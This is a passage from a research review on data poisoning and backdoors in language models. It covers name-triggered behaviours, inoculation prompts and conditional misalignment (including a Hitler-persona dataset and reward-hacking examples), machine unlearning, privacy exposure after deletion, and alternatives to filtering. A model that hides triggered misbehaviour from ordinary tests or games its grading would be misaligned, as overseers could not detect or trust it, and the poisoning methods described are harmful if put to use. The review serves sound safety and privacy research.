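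Measurements of the internal activations of two of the models support this account. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the instruction to answer in German shifts Qwen3-8B's activations. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists shifted the activations slightly in that direction, by 100 units for Michael and 51 units for other names, though the model never answered in German at the end of training. Training on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones shifted them by 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

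The regression can't explain why Gemma learned the habit from poisoned lists alone, because its L stays near 0 without clean data, however large n_p is. It also leaves out the training algorithm, which had a large effect. Gemma never answered in German when the researchers trained it with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

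### Old bird names and mislabelled digits

A similar effect appears in data that no teacher model wrote. Earlier research found that GPT-4.1 began to answer like someone from the nineteenth century after training on obsolete bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*. Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael in front of 600 such examples. In the clean examples, James or Alice asked for bird names from the same book that are still in use.

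After training on the 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered 8.1% of Michael's questions in a nineteenth-century style. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate was 71.9%. The rate for the other names stayed at about 6% or lower. Gemma reached 77.3%, but 7.7% in a control with 100 poisoned examples and the same total number of examples and training steps.

These percentages are probably too high, because another language model judged the answers and applied a loose standard. The researchers checked 220 of the answers it had counted and found a coherent nineteenth-century persona in 55.5%. Much of the rest contained only old-fashioned fragments, but these fragments appeared only in answers to Michael, so the difference between the names is real.

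Gemma's rate was highest when the clean examples contrasted most closely with the poisoned ones. In sets of 5,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, the rate was 74.3% when the clean answers gave modern names for the birds in the poisoned examples, and 32.0% when they gave Audubon's names for other birds, which are still in use.

Researchers also found the effect in a small image classifier. They took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, added a white patch in one corner and labelled them all as 7. They fine-tuned the classifier on these and on correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When they then put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the fine-tuning data, this rose to 60.5%.

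All these networks trained for the same number of steps, so the network with clean data processed each poisoned digit about 8 times instead of 38. More data alone doesn't explain the increase either, because adding 9,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the rate to 6.2%.

Without the clean digits, the network classified 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. Adding the clean digits corrected this, but it also extended the patch's effect to kinds of digit that the researchers had never poisoned. Someone who tested only unpatched digits would have seen a large improvement and missed the patch's wider effect.

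### Inoculation prompts

Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. One response is to filter out the bad examples. Another is to keep them, train with a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour (an inoculation prompt), and drop that prompt when people use the model.

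In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of training a model on code that cheats on its tests. They add an instruction to hard-code the solution, so that the model associates cheating with the instruction instead of learning to cheat in general. Tan and colleagues (2026) developed the same idea in a separate paper with the same main title. They trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying it always speaks Spanish. When tested without the instruction, the model wrote in capitals but stayed in English.

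Inoculation prompting can work very well on ordinary tests. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts lowered emergent misalignment in three models from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

But the behaviour can remain in the model and return under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then misbehaved under several innocent instructions, including one telling it to be a truth-seeking AI. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. "Conditional misalignment" is the researchers' term for misbehaviour that appears only with certain cues.

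Their most extreme case was a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. It mixes 90 harmless-looking answers that match his biography, all in a distinctive format, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that answer at most 1% of the time when the prompt was absent. When it was present, the rate was close to 100%, excluding one model in which inoculation had failed.

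Even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. Results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under wording very similar to that prompt.

A prompt's resemblance to the inoculation prompt seems to matter more than its meaning in bringing the trained behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that brought back more of the behaviour produced internal activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than textual similarity did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the description of bad behaviour with a newly learned token and found that a negated version of the prompt often still triggered misalignment.

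Clarke and colleagues tested whether clean data can strengthen this kind of trigger. Their poisoned examples were reward-hacking answers to small tasks, such as a definition stuffed with keywords because the user had promised to count them. Each came with an inoculation prompt telling the model to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, each paired with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Every training set had 970 examples. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

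| Share of examples poisoned | With the inoculation prompt | With the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 27% | 15.7% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 6.7% | 3.2–5.9% |

The rates with the inoculation prompt are slightly high because the researchers reported each run at its worst point in training. Measured the same way, models trained only on clean data had a rate of 5.4%. This bias is too small to explain the gap between 6.7% and 15.7%, but the effect is much smaller than in the German experiment. The effect was also weaker when the clean data was less similar, with rates of 9.7% for general instructions and 6.0% for school mathematics.

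### Whether the added prompt is the real cause

An inoculated model is trained with one prompt and used with another. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that the change of prompt alone can weaken whatever the model learned. In several of their experiments, training with an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus, also reduced unwanted traits. Inoculation prompts with fixed wording often suppressed wanted traits too. Varying the wording restored the wanted traits, but usually some of the unwanted ones as well.

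The objection means that comparing an inoculated model with one trained without an added prompt overstates how much the prompt's meaning contributes. But the change of prompt between training and testing can't explain the whole effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that asked for the bad trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and some protection remained even when the model was tested with the same inoculation prompt used in training.

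The objection is also weaker for the mixtures in *Homeopathic Learning*. Clarke and colleagues compared models under the same prompts at test time. An unfamiliar prompt also can't explain why clean data made the model worse under a prompt it had seen in training.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that a clean example's prompt matters as well as its content. They studied data in which most answers combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as technical language in harmful financial advice. Filtering out every such answer would leave few examples of the wanted trait, so they instead attached the inoculation prompt to the mixed answers and a variety of ordinary prompts to a small clean set, which they repeated until it made up a quarter of training. On average across six pairs of traits, this reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts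 and preserved more of the wanted one than inoculating everything did.

The effect of a sorting error depended on its direction. Mixed answers that the researchers deliberately placed among the clean ones increased the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts. Clean answers placed among the mixed ones had little effect under ordinary prompts, but they weakened the trait under the inoculation prompt roughly in proportion to their share.

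The regression predicts this last result. If half of the 100 poisoned examples in the toy dataset become clean but keep the trigger, the trigger's weight falls from 0.99 to 0.49. Clean examples make the trigger a better predictor of the trait unless they contain it, in which case they make it a worse one.

### What this implies for a filter that misses some bad examples

Clarke and colleagues added clean data to poisoned data but did not test a filter, so any conclusion about filtering is an inference from their results. That inference depends on what happens after the filter removes data.

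A filter that removes every poisoned example removes the source of the backdoor. If it removes only some and nothing replaces them, the regression predicts that the backdoor becomes weaker or stays about the same, because L never rises when n_p falls. The German experiment is consistent with this. With 100,000 clean lists in the data, the rate depended on the number of poisoned lists as follows.

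| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 72% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 400 | 0% |

A filter that caught 70% of the 5,000 poisoned lists would barely have weakened the backdoor, while one that caught 92%, leaving 400, would have prevented it. In the first case, the backdoor survives because of the lists the filter missed, and removing the others does no harm. Leaving 400 poisoned examples is not safe in general, however. The minimum needed to create a backdoor seems to depend on how many examples the model processes at once, and other kinds of backdoor need fewer.

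Filtering could do harm if the developer replaces the examples it removes. Suppose all 30,000 lists in a training set are poisoned, a filter catches 21,000 of them, and the developer replaces those with clean lists. The set now has 9,000 poisoned lists and 21,000 clean ones. Training on that mixture produced German answers 58.7% of the time, whereas training on the unfiltered set produced none. The clean lists would be responsible for the change, since the 9,000 missed lists would probably have taught the model nothing by themselves.

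Developers commonly replace removed examples with new ones, but for this effect to occur, the new examples would have to closely resemble the poisoned ones and lack their trigger. It is also unusual for most of a dataset to be poisoned, though this could happen if a developer bought a specialised dataset from one supplier or generated it with one faulty model.

One result suggests that deleting poisoned examples without replacing them might sometimes increase misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained student models on number lists from a teacher model that was misaligned only towards Michael. With 150,000 poisoned and 150,000 clean lists, the student was misaligned in 26% of its answers to Michael. With 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, the rate was 70%. The second set could be made from the first by deletion alone, mostly of poisoned lists. The regression predicts the opposite result,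 and the researchers have no explanation. The smaller set also meant fewer training steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture.

A partial filter can also make misbehaviour harder to notice. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. Models trained only on the code misbehaved on all sorts of questions. When the code made up 90% of the data or less, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the code in training, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and 22.3% with 20%. For GPT-4.1, the two rates were 43.3% and 31.2%. A filter that lowered the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% would therefore have removed most of the bad data but only slightly reduced the misalignment that this instruction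 triggers.

On a few individual questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share grew further, a pattern not visible in the averages. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the differences were too large to be noise.

Removing ordinary examples by mistake carries a different risk, because they can keep a bad habit from spreading. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, models trained on 1,500 pieces of risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 19–25% of the time. When the training data also included 30,000 ordinary instructions, with no trigger anywhere, the rate was 3.4–6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. A filter that removed the ordinary examples but missed the risky ones would push the model back towards the higher rate.

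### Unbalanced blocks of fine-tuning data

Because an example's effect depends on the data beside it, a model can learn bad habits even when every example is correct. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied habits that arise because developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate blocks, each written for one purpose. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, for example, told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

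The researchers traced a similar habit in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. One block of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to challenge mistaken users. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they did not, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers correctly reject the premise. The model learned to reject any question in that form, so it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

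Murray and colleagues trained new versions with different numbers of these 250 examples and different numbers of questions about real inventions, answered normally. Removing the rejections made the model deny fewer true facts, as did adding normal answers or leaving out the rest of the block. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the model kept the skill the examples were meant to teach even without them. The amount of data can't explain the change, because the full training set has about 940,000 prompts.

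A filter for accuracy would not have found these examples, since every answer was right. The problem was that the dataset lacked similar questions with the opposite answer. A filter could create the same problem in a balanced dataset, for instance by deleting questions about real inventions because they seem too easy. The model might then deny more true facts, as the versions trained with fewer normal answers did in the experiment.

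Vocabulary can become tied to a behaviour in the same way. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single collection of programming tasks. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions about language with code. Here the link came from how the developers combined their sources, but a filter that removed formal writing on other subjects would strengthen it.

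## What happens when data is deleted for privacy or after training

Developers sometimes learn only after training that an example should not have been in the data. A person may withdraw consent, a copyright holder may object, or staff may find poisoned examples in the training data of a model that people already use. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the research on late removal to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Lawyers still disagree about how that right applies to a trained model. Draft European guidelines from July 2026 extend the legal test for anonymous data to AI models but do not address erasure, according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026). In Britain, ten large AI companies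 made or promised changes to their data protection in October 2026, including better ways for people to exercise their rights (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

Training spreads an example's influence across a model's parameters, so a developer can't delete the example from the model the way they would delete a row from a database. The most reliable remedy is to remove the example from the dataset and train a new model from scratch, but for a large model this is too expensive to do for every deletion request. A cheaper method, SISA, divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so one deletion requires retraining only one model. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With ten equal shards, 30 random deletions affect more than nine shards on average.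 Developers also have to set up SISA before training, so it can't help with a model they trained in the ordinary way.

Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model's parameters, aiming for a model that retraining could have produced. Like the definition of memorisation, the definition of success compares probabilities. In the version that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a method succeeds if, for every set R of possible models,

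Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Nearly all the unlearning methods that guarantee an example's influence is gone were developed for classifiers and similar models. Bogen and colleagues point out that most methods for language models only make unwanted outputs less likely. The developer then has to test whether the example's influence is gone, and Brännvall and colleagues warn that a failed attack may only mean that the test was too weak. Unlearning also can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

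### Removing examples and removing abilities

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. The first, which they call untraining, is to remove the influence of particular examples. The second is to remove everything a model has learned about a concept or behaviour, including what it learned from examples that nobody has listed. They would keep the word "unlearning" for the second.

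In their illustration, someone deletes two circles and a star from a dataset with many circles and few stars. A model retrained on the rest still recognises the two deleted circles, because it learned about circles from the others, but it no longer recognises the deleted star. This completely succeeds as untraining, but it does nothing for someone who wanted the model to lose the ability to recognise circles.

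A privacy request normally calls for untraining, while removing knowledge of biological weapons from a finished model calls for unlearning in the narrow sense. O'Brien and colleagues pursued the same goal by filtering data before training. Copyright claims can involve both untraining and unlearning. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, left out copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but people's own photographs in the training data showed the character, and the model could still draw him.

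### The privacy onion effect

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. That alone can reveal a secret, for instance if every record came from a patient with the same disease. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) asked whether deleting the examples most exposed to this attack would make the rest safe.

The researchers first measured the exposure of each of the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the photos and, for each photo, compared the confidence of models that had trained on it with that of models that had not. They then guessed whether a given model had trained on the photo by checking which group its confidence fitted better. A photo's exposure was the share of correct guesses, with 50% expected by chance.

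The researchers deleted the 5,000 most exposed photos and repeated the procedure on the other 45,000. Most of the deleted photos were unusual and some had wrong labels, like the memorised images in Feldman and Zhang's experiments. The table shows how many training photos the attack identified when it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 photos from outside the training data.

| Photos attacked | Training data | Identified |
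|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | Drawn from all 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed | Drawn from all 50,000 | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 | Drawn from the 45,000 | 0.6% |

Deletion lowered the overall rate from 1.5% to 0.6%, but it also made the remaining photos about six times as easy to identify. Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed examples uncovers another.

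The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Deleting 5,000 random photos left the attack's success almost unchanged, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The exposure scores were also very stable, with two separate sets of 100,000 models agreeing on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photos. To test whether the deletion had freed capacity in the model for memorising other photos, the researchers replaced the deleted photos with 5,000 from a different collection and gave them random labels. These were at least as odd as the deleted photos, but the remaining 45,000 stayed just as exposed.

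### Why exposure depends on the other data

Either of the two almost identical penguin photos described earlier is enough for a model to recognise penguins. While the second photo is in the training data, the model is confident about the first whether or not it trained on it, so an attacker can't use that confidence to work out if it did. If the owner of the second photo has it deleted, the model will be confident about the first only if it trained on it, and the attacker can then tell whether the first photo was in the training data.

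Carlini and colleagues found that real photos protect each other in this way. They studied the ten photos without duplicates whose exposure had risen most, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means the attack always succeeds. Deleting all 5,000 photos had raised their average exposure from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 most influential ones for each photo produced more than half of that rise. For ten photos chosen at random, a similar deletion raised the average only from 0.34 to 0.42. A few neighbours can therefore greatly affect a photo's privacy, but for most photos the effect is modest.

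A privacy test applies only to the exact dataset used to train the model. Someone may leave their data in because a test shows little risk, then become exposed when other people withdraw theirs. Carlini and colleagues also note that someone could abuse deletion requests to expose another person's data.

Deletion doesn't fully protect the person who asks for it. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has been retrained without one person's records. If a user supplies some public facts about that person, the model may still infer something about their health from patterns it learned in the records of many similar people.

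### Email addresses in a language model

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found an onion effect in a language model's output. They inserted real email addresses into encyclopedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. They gave the model 25,000 prompts and collected every training address that appeared in its output. After deleting those addresses, they fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and used the same prompts.

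New addresses appeared, and the researchers had to repeat the cycle four times before the prompts produced no more. Other prompts might still have produced some. The first model had already assigned the newly exposed addresses a higher probability than addresses that never appeared, so they were probably close to being memorised from the start.

Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. The researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data to check whether this was due to chance in training. The models retrained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than these five did.

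Another of their experiments suggests that deletion can also protect the addresses that remain. They trained ten models on progressively larger sets of addresses and generated text from them with some randomness in the word choice. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the ones in the smaller set. By the same logic, deleting many addresses should protect the remaining ones on average, though it may expose a few that had been safe.

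Evidence about whole groups is mixed. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) retrained image classifiers after deleting part of the data. On CIFAR-10, an attack correctly identified 90.87% of the remaining training images as training images, up from 80.27% before the deletion. The rise on three other datasets was between 6.6 and 11.1 percentage points. These figures leave out false positives, so some of the rise could come from the attack labelling more images as training images, whether or not they were.

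By contrast, *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) reports that repeated deletions hardly changed the average success of membership inference against a ransomware detector built with SISA, with small increases only under the heaviest deletion. Both results can be correct, since the methods and datasets differ. An average is also a poor measure of a risk concentrated in a few unusual records.

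### Damage to other knowledge

Bogen and colleagues also warn that when unlearning removes a chosen set of facts from the training data, it might change how a model answers questions about seemingly unrelated facts. Methods that suppress unwanted outputs can suppress harmless ones too. Both effects are hard to predict and may make the model less useful.

This is a general warning, without a measurement of how often it happens. Feldman and Zhang's retraining experiment did measure a loss of this kind, but on images that resembled the deleted ones. Most of the recent measurements are of approximate unlearning, where the method itself can cause damage that the absence of the data would not.

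The simplest such method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to *raise* the loss on the text that the model should forget. Let g_f be the direction in which the loss on that text rises fastest, and g_o the same for some other text. A small step of size η along g_f changes the loss on the other text by about

η × (g_f · g_o)

so the model gets worse at both whenever the directions partly agree. For example, if g_f = (3, 1), g_o = (1, 2) and η = 0.1, the loss rises by 1.0 on the text to forget and by 0.5 on the other text.

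Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage spreads. They made 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, covering ten topics, and had language models unlearn one set at a time. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice questions correctly before and after gradient ascent.

| Subject of the questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The passages to forget | 61.4% | 52.1% |
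| Other passages on the same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The loss on unrelated topics was nearly a third as large as the loss on the target. Retraining without 50 passages would probably have almost no effect on other topics, since a model of this kind learns from so much text. Most of the damage to them therefore seems to come from the method rather than the missing data.

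Two other methods did far less damage, but they also made the models forget less. Su and colleagues measured forgetting by perplexity, which rises as a text becomes harder for a model to predict. Gradient ascent multiplied Llama's perplexity on the passages to forget by about 5, while the milder methods multiplied it by at most 1.65 in either of the two models tested. With all three methods, the effect was strongest on the passages to forget, weaker on other texts about the same topic and weakest on texts about other topics. Before unlearning began, the researchers could predict much of the variation in damage from features of the texts, such as how similar they were in meaning and vocabulary.

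*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) examined the removal of an ability instead of particular passages. It tested eight methods for removing knowledge related to biological weapons, using 352,961 questions on subjects at different distances from the target. All eight lowered accuracy most on subjects close to the target. With some methods, accuracy recovered smoothly on more distant subjects, while others caused steep losses at every distance. The two methods tested on several model families produced nearly the same pattern in each, so the choice of method seems to matter more than the choice of model.

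Some loss of related knowledge is unavoidable, because knowledge of anthrax overlaps with ordinary immunology. But the methods also removed too little of the dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell much less on questions about closely related subjects than on the original test questions, so a developer who used only the original test would overestimate how much dangerous knowledge was gone. A general knowledge test alone could also miss the damage to nearby subjects.

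Unlearning some people's personal data can also affect other people's data, but *PrivUn* (2026) reports that these effects don't follow social connections. In one test, unlearning 5% of the personal data from a collection of Enron emails reduced the recovery rate under one kind of attack to below 1%, both for that data and for data that was supposed to stay. Under another kind of attack, both remained easy to recover. The method had apparently made the model less likely to reveal personal details of any kind without removing them.

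### When developers know only some of the bad examples

Retraining without the deleted examples removes their influence completely, but this helps little if similar examples remain. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied the case where a developer discovers bad data after training and can identify only part of it. They created a backdoor by adding a small white patch to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and giving them all the same label. They then removed different fractions of these images and retrained.

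Retraining did not help when the developer knew of fewer than 400 of the 500 poisoned images. The rest were enough to maintain the backdoor, much as 1,500 of the 5,000 poisoned number lists were in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment. These failures come from missed examples, so they are not a side effect of deletion. In the terms used earlier, retraining achieves only untraining, when the developer needs unlearning.

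One of the approximate methods tested, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did much better. It shrinks the parameters that matter far more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when the developer knew of only 50 of the 500 bad images. But it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while retraining caused no such loss.

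The same method failed completely when the researchers had instead swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. Retraining helped here, and helped more as the developer identified more of the wrong labels. Goel and colleagues suggest that a backdoor depends heavily on a few parameters, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. Measurements support this, as the most extreme parameters mattered about 800 times as much to the known backdoor images as to the rest of the data, compared with less than 200 times for the swapped labels.

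These experiments used small image classifiers and assumed that the known bad examples were a random sample of all the bad ones and that no clean examples were flagged by mistake. Developers who find only the most obvious bad examples may do worse. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) again notes that retraining is not the right standard when unidentified bad data stays in the training set, and that correction becomes harder as the share of bad data that has been identified shrinks.

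## Alternatives to deletion and ways to test a filter

Instead of deleting harmful text from a dataset, a developer can hide only the harmful words, mark the text as harmful, rewrite it, or confine what the model learns from it to a removable part of the network. Each method has its own drawbacks and side effects.

### Hiding words instead of documents

Document filters throw away harmless sentences along with harmful ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving biology. They worked in three steps:

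1. They ran an existing language model over sample texts and found 600 internal features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it strongly, and then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that triggered a weaker response.
2. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set.
3. They trained new models with the flagged tokens left out of the loss.

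The loss in the third step is

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

where m_t is 0 if the classifier flagged token x_t and 1 otherwise. In one version, loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context for later words, so it can learn something about them indirectly. In the other, removal, a placeholder also takes the place of each flagged token. This hides the medical words completely but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

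At equal loss on medical text, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering. Rathi and Radford also calculated how much computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, it needed about 1/30 of the computing used for the document-filtered model and less than 1/7,000 of that used for the model trained with token removal. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but not on questions about other sciences or the humanities.

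The researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models trained without toxic text recognise toxicity less well. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model can recognise medicine by its unfamiliar words, whereas toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in other text. In a further test that supports this, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to explain vaccines but refuse to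 help modify a virus would need it to make that kind of finer distinction.

Token filtering also depends on good labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold partly made up for a poor classifier in larger models, but it also raised the loss on harmless text.

### Marking harmful text

Tagging keeps the text and adds a marker to it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split documents into sentences, scored each sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on all the sentences and their markers, then used the "good" marker to start the model's output when generating text. The average toxicity of the output was 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141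 after ordinary training. Tagging also offered a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than filtering did, but in a separate test on Python code, filtering was better at preventing style guide violations.

Tagging lets a model learn from examples that a filter would remove, but the tags still carry the classifier's bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are insults, and a classifier tags 90 of them "bad", along with 45 of the 900 polite ones. The sentences tagged "good" then include 10 insults among 865, or 1.2%. A model that learns the tags perfectly will produce insults at that rate after a "good" tag, as if it had trained on only those 865 sentences. Similarly, if an image classifier wrongly flags more women than men, a model prompted with the "good" tag will draw too few women, just as a model trained on filtered data would.

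Maini and colleagues inserted a single tag at random positions in harmful web documents, so that it made up 5% of the text. When the model wrote, a search procedure kept several possible continuations and repeatedly discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag, according to the model's own predictions. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, this model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with 20.0% for the best version without tags. Introducing the tag only during fine-tuning resulted in about 30% compliance. The 8% depends on the search procedure as well as the training data, so running the model without the search gives less protection.

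*Introspective X Training* (2026) is the largest test of a similar idea, though its goal was quality instead of safety. A model wrote a critique of each training text, and the critique preceded the text during training. This made training up to 2.8 times as efficient, with models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters and up to 18 trillion tokens.

Behaviour tied to a tag can also appear without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used invented documents to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that AI systems misbehave only in a context marked by a new token, then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that token in the instructions. Tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions but not trained on the documents. Prompts that resembled the training instructions still brought back some of the misbehaviour.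 The results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and an ordinary inoculation prompt worked at least as well.

### Rewriting the text

Rewriting a document keeps its subject but changes how the text treats it. Maini and colleagues had a language model produce about 100 billion tokens of rewritten documents in 12 styles, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. Training on these documents made their model comply with fewer harmful requests.

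Rewriting can remove facts, as one of their published examples shows. The original web page, about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent explains racism to a child who has seen the picture. The part they printed leaves out the place, the year and the souvenir trade, and adds people hanging from trees, which the original doesn't mention. A model trained on the new version would learn that lynching was wrong, but it would learn less history and one detail that may be false. The model that does the rewriting may also pass on its own habits, as Gemini did when it wrote another model's fine-tuning answers.

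In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) combined Maini and colleagues' rewritten texts, refusal dialogues and tags. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety material from the start, one after 20% of training and one after 60%, while a fourth trained only on safe documents. Before any fine-tuning, and without the search procedure, the safe-only model was the least safe and the two that received the material later were the safest. With the search procedure, introducing the material from the start worked best.

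The safe-only model also seems to have learned fewer facts. It answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the safety material throughout. Their averages over seven tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%. Models that received the material earlier refused fewer harmless requests. But a later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and amount.

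Developers also rewrite text that is merely badly written. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes using a language model to improve documents that quality filters would discard. According to *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), mixing the rewritten documents with well-written ones consistently improved the trained models.

### Confining what a model learns

In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which examples change which parameters, by blocking some of the updates. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version with five steps:

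1. Reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. On text labelled as being about that subject, update only the reserved part.
3. On text known to be harmless, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. On text with uncertain labels, train normally.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to 0.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. The researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

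Shilov and colleagues attribute this to absorption, meaning that once the reserved part has learned some Spanish from the labelled examples, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates that part. They measured the size of the updates and found this pattern, although the difference was weaker in the rest of the network.

They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. A narrow filter deleted only biology articles, and a strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Gradient routing removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It preserved the neighbouring subjects better than the strict filter but not as well as the narrow one. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%, whereas both filters slightly improved it because they left more of a fixed training budget for other subjects.

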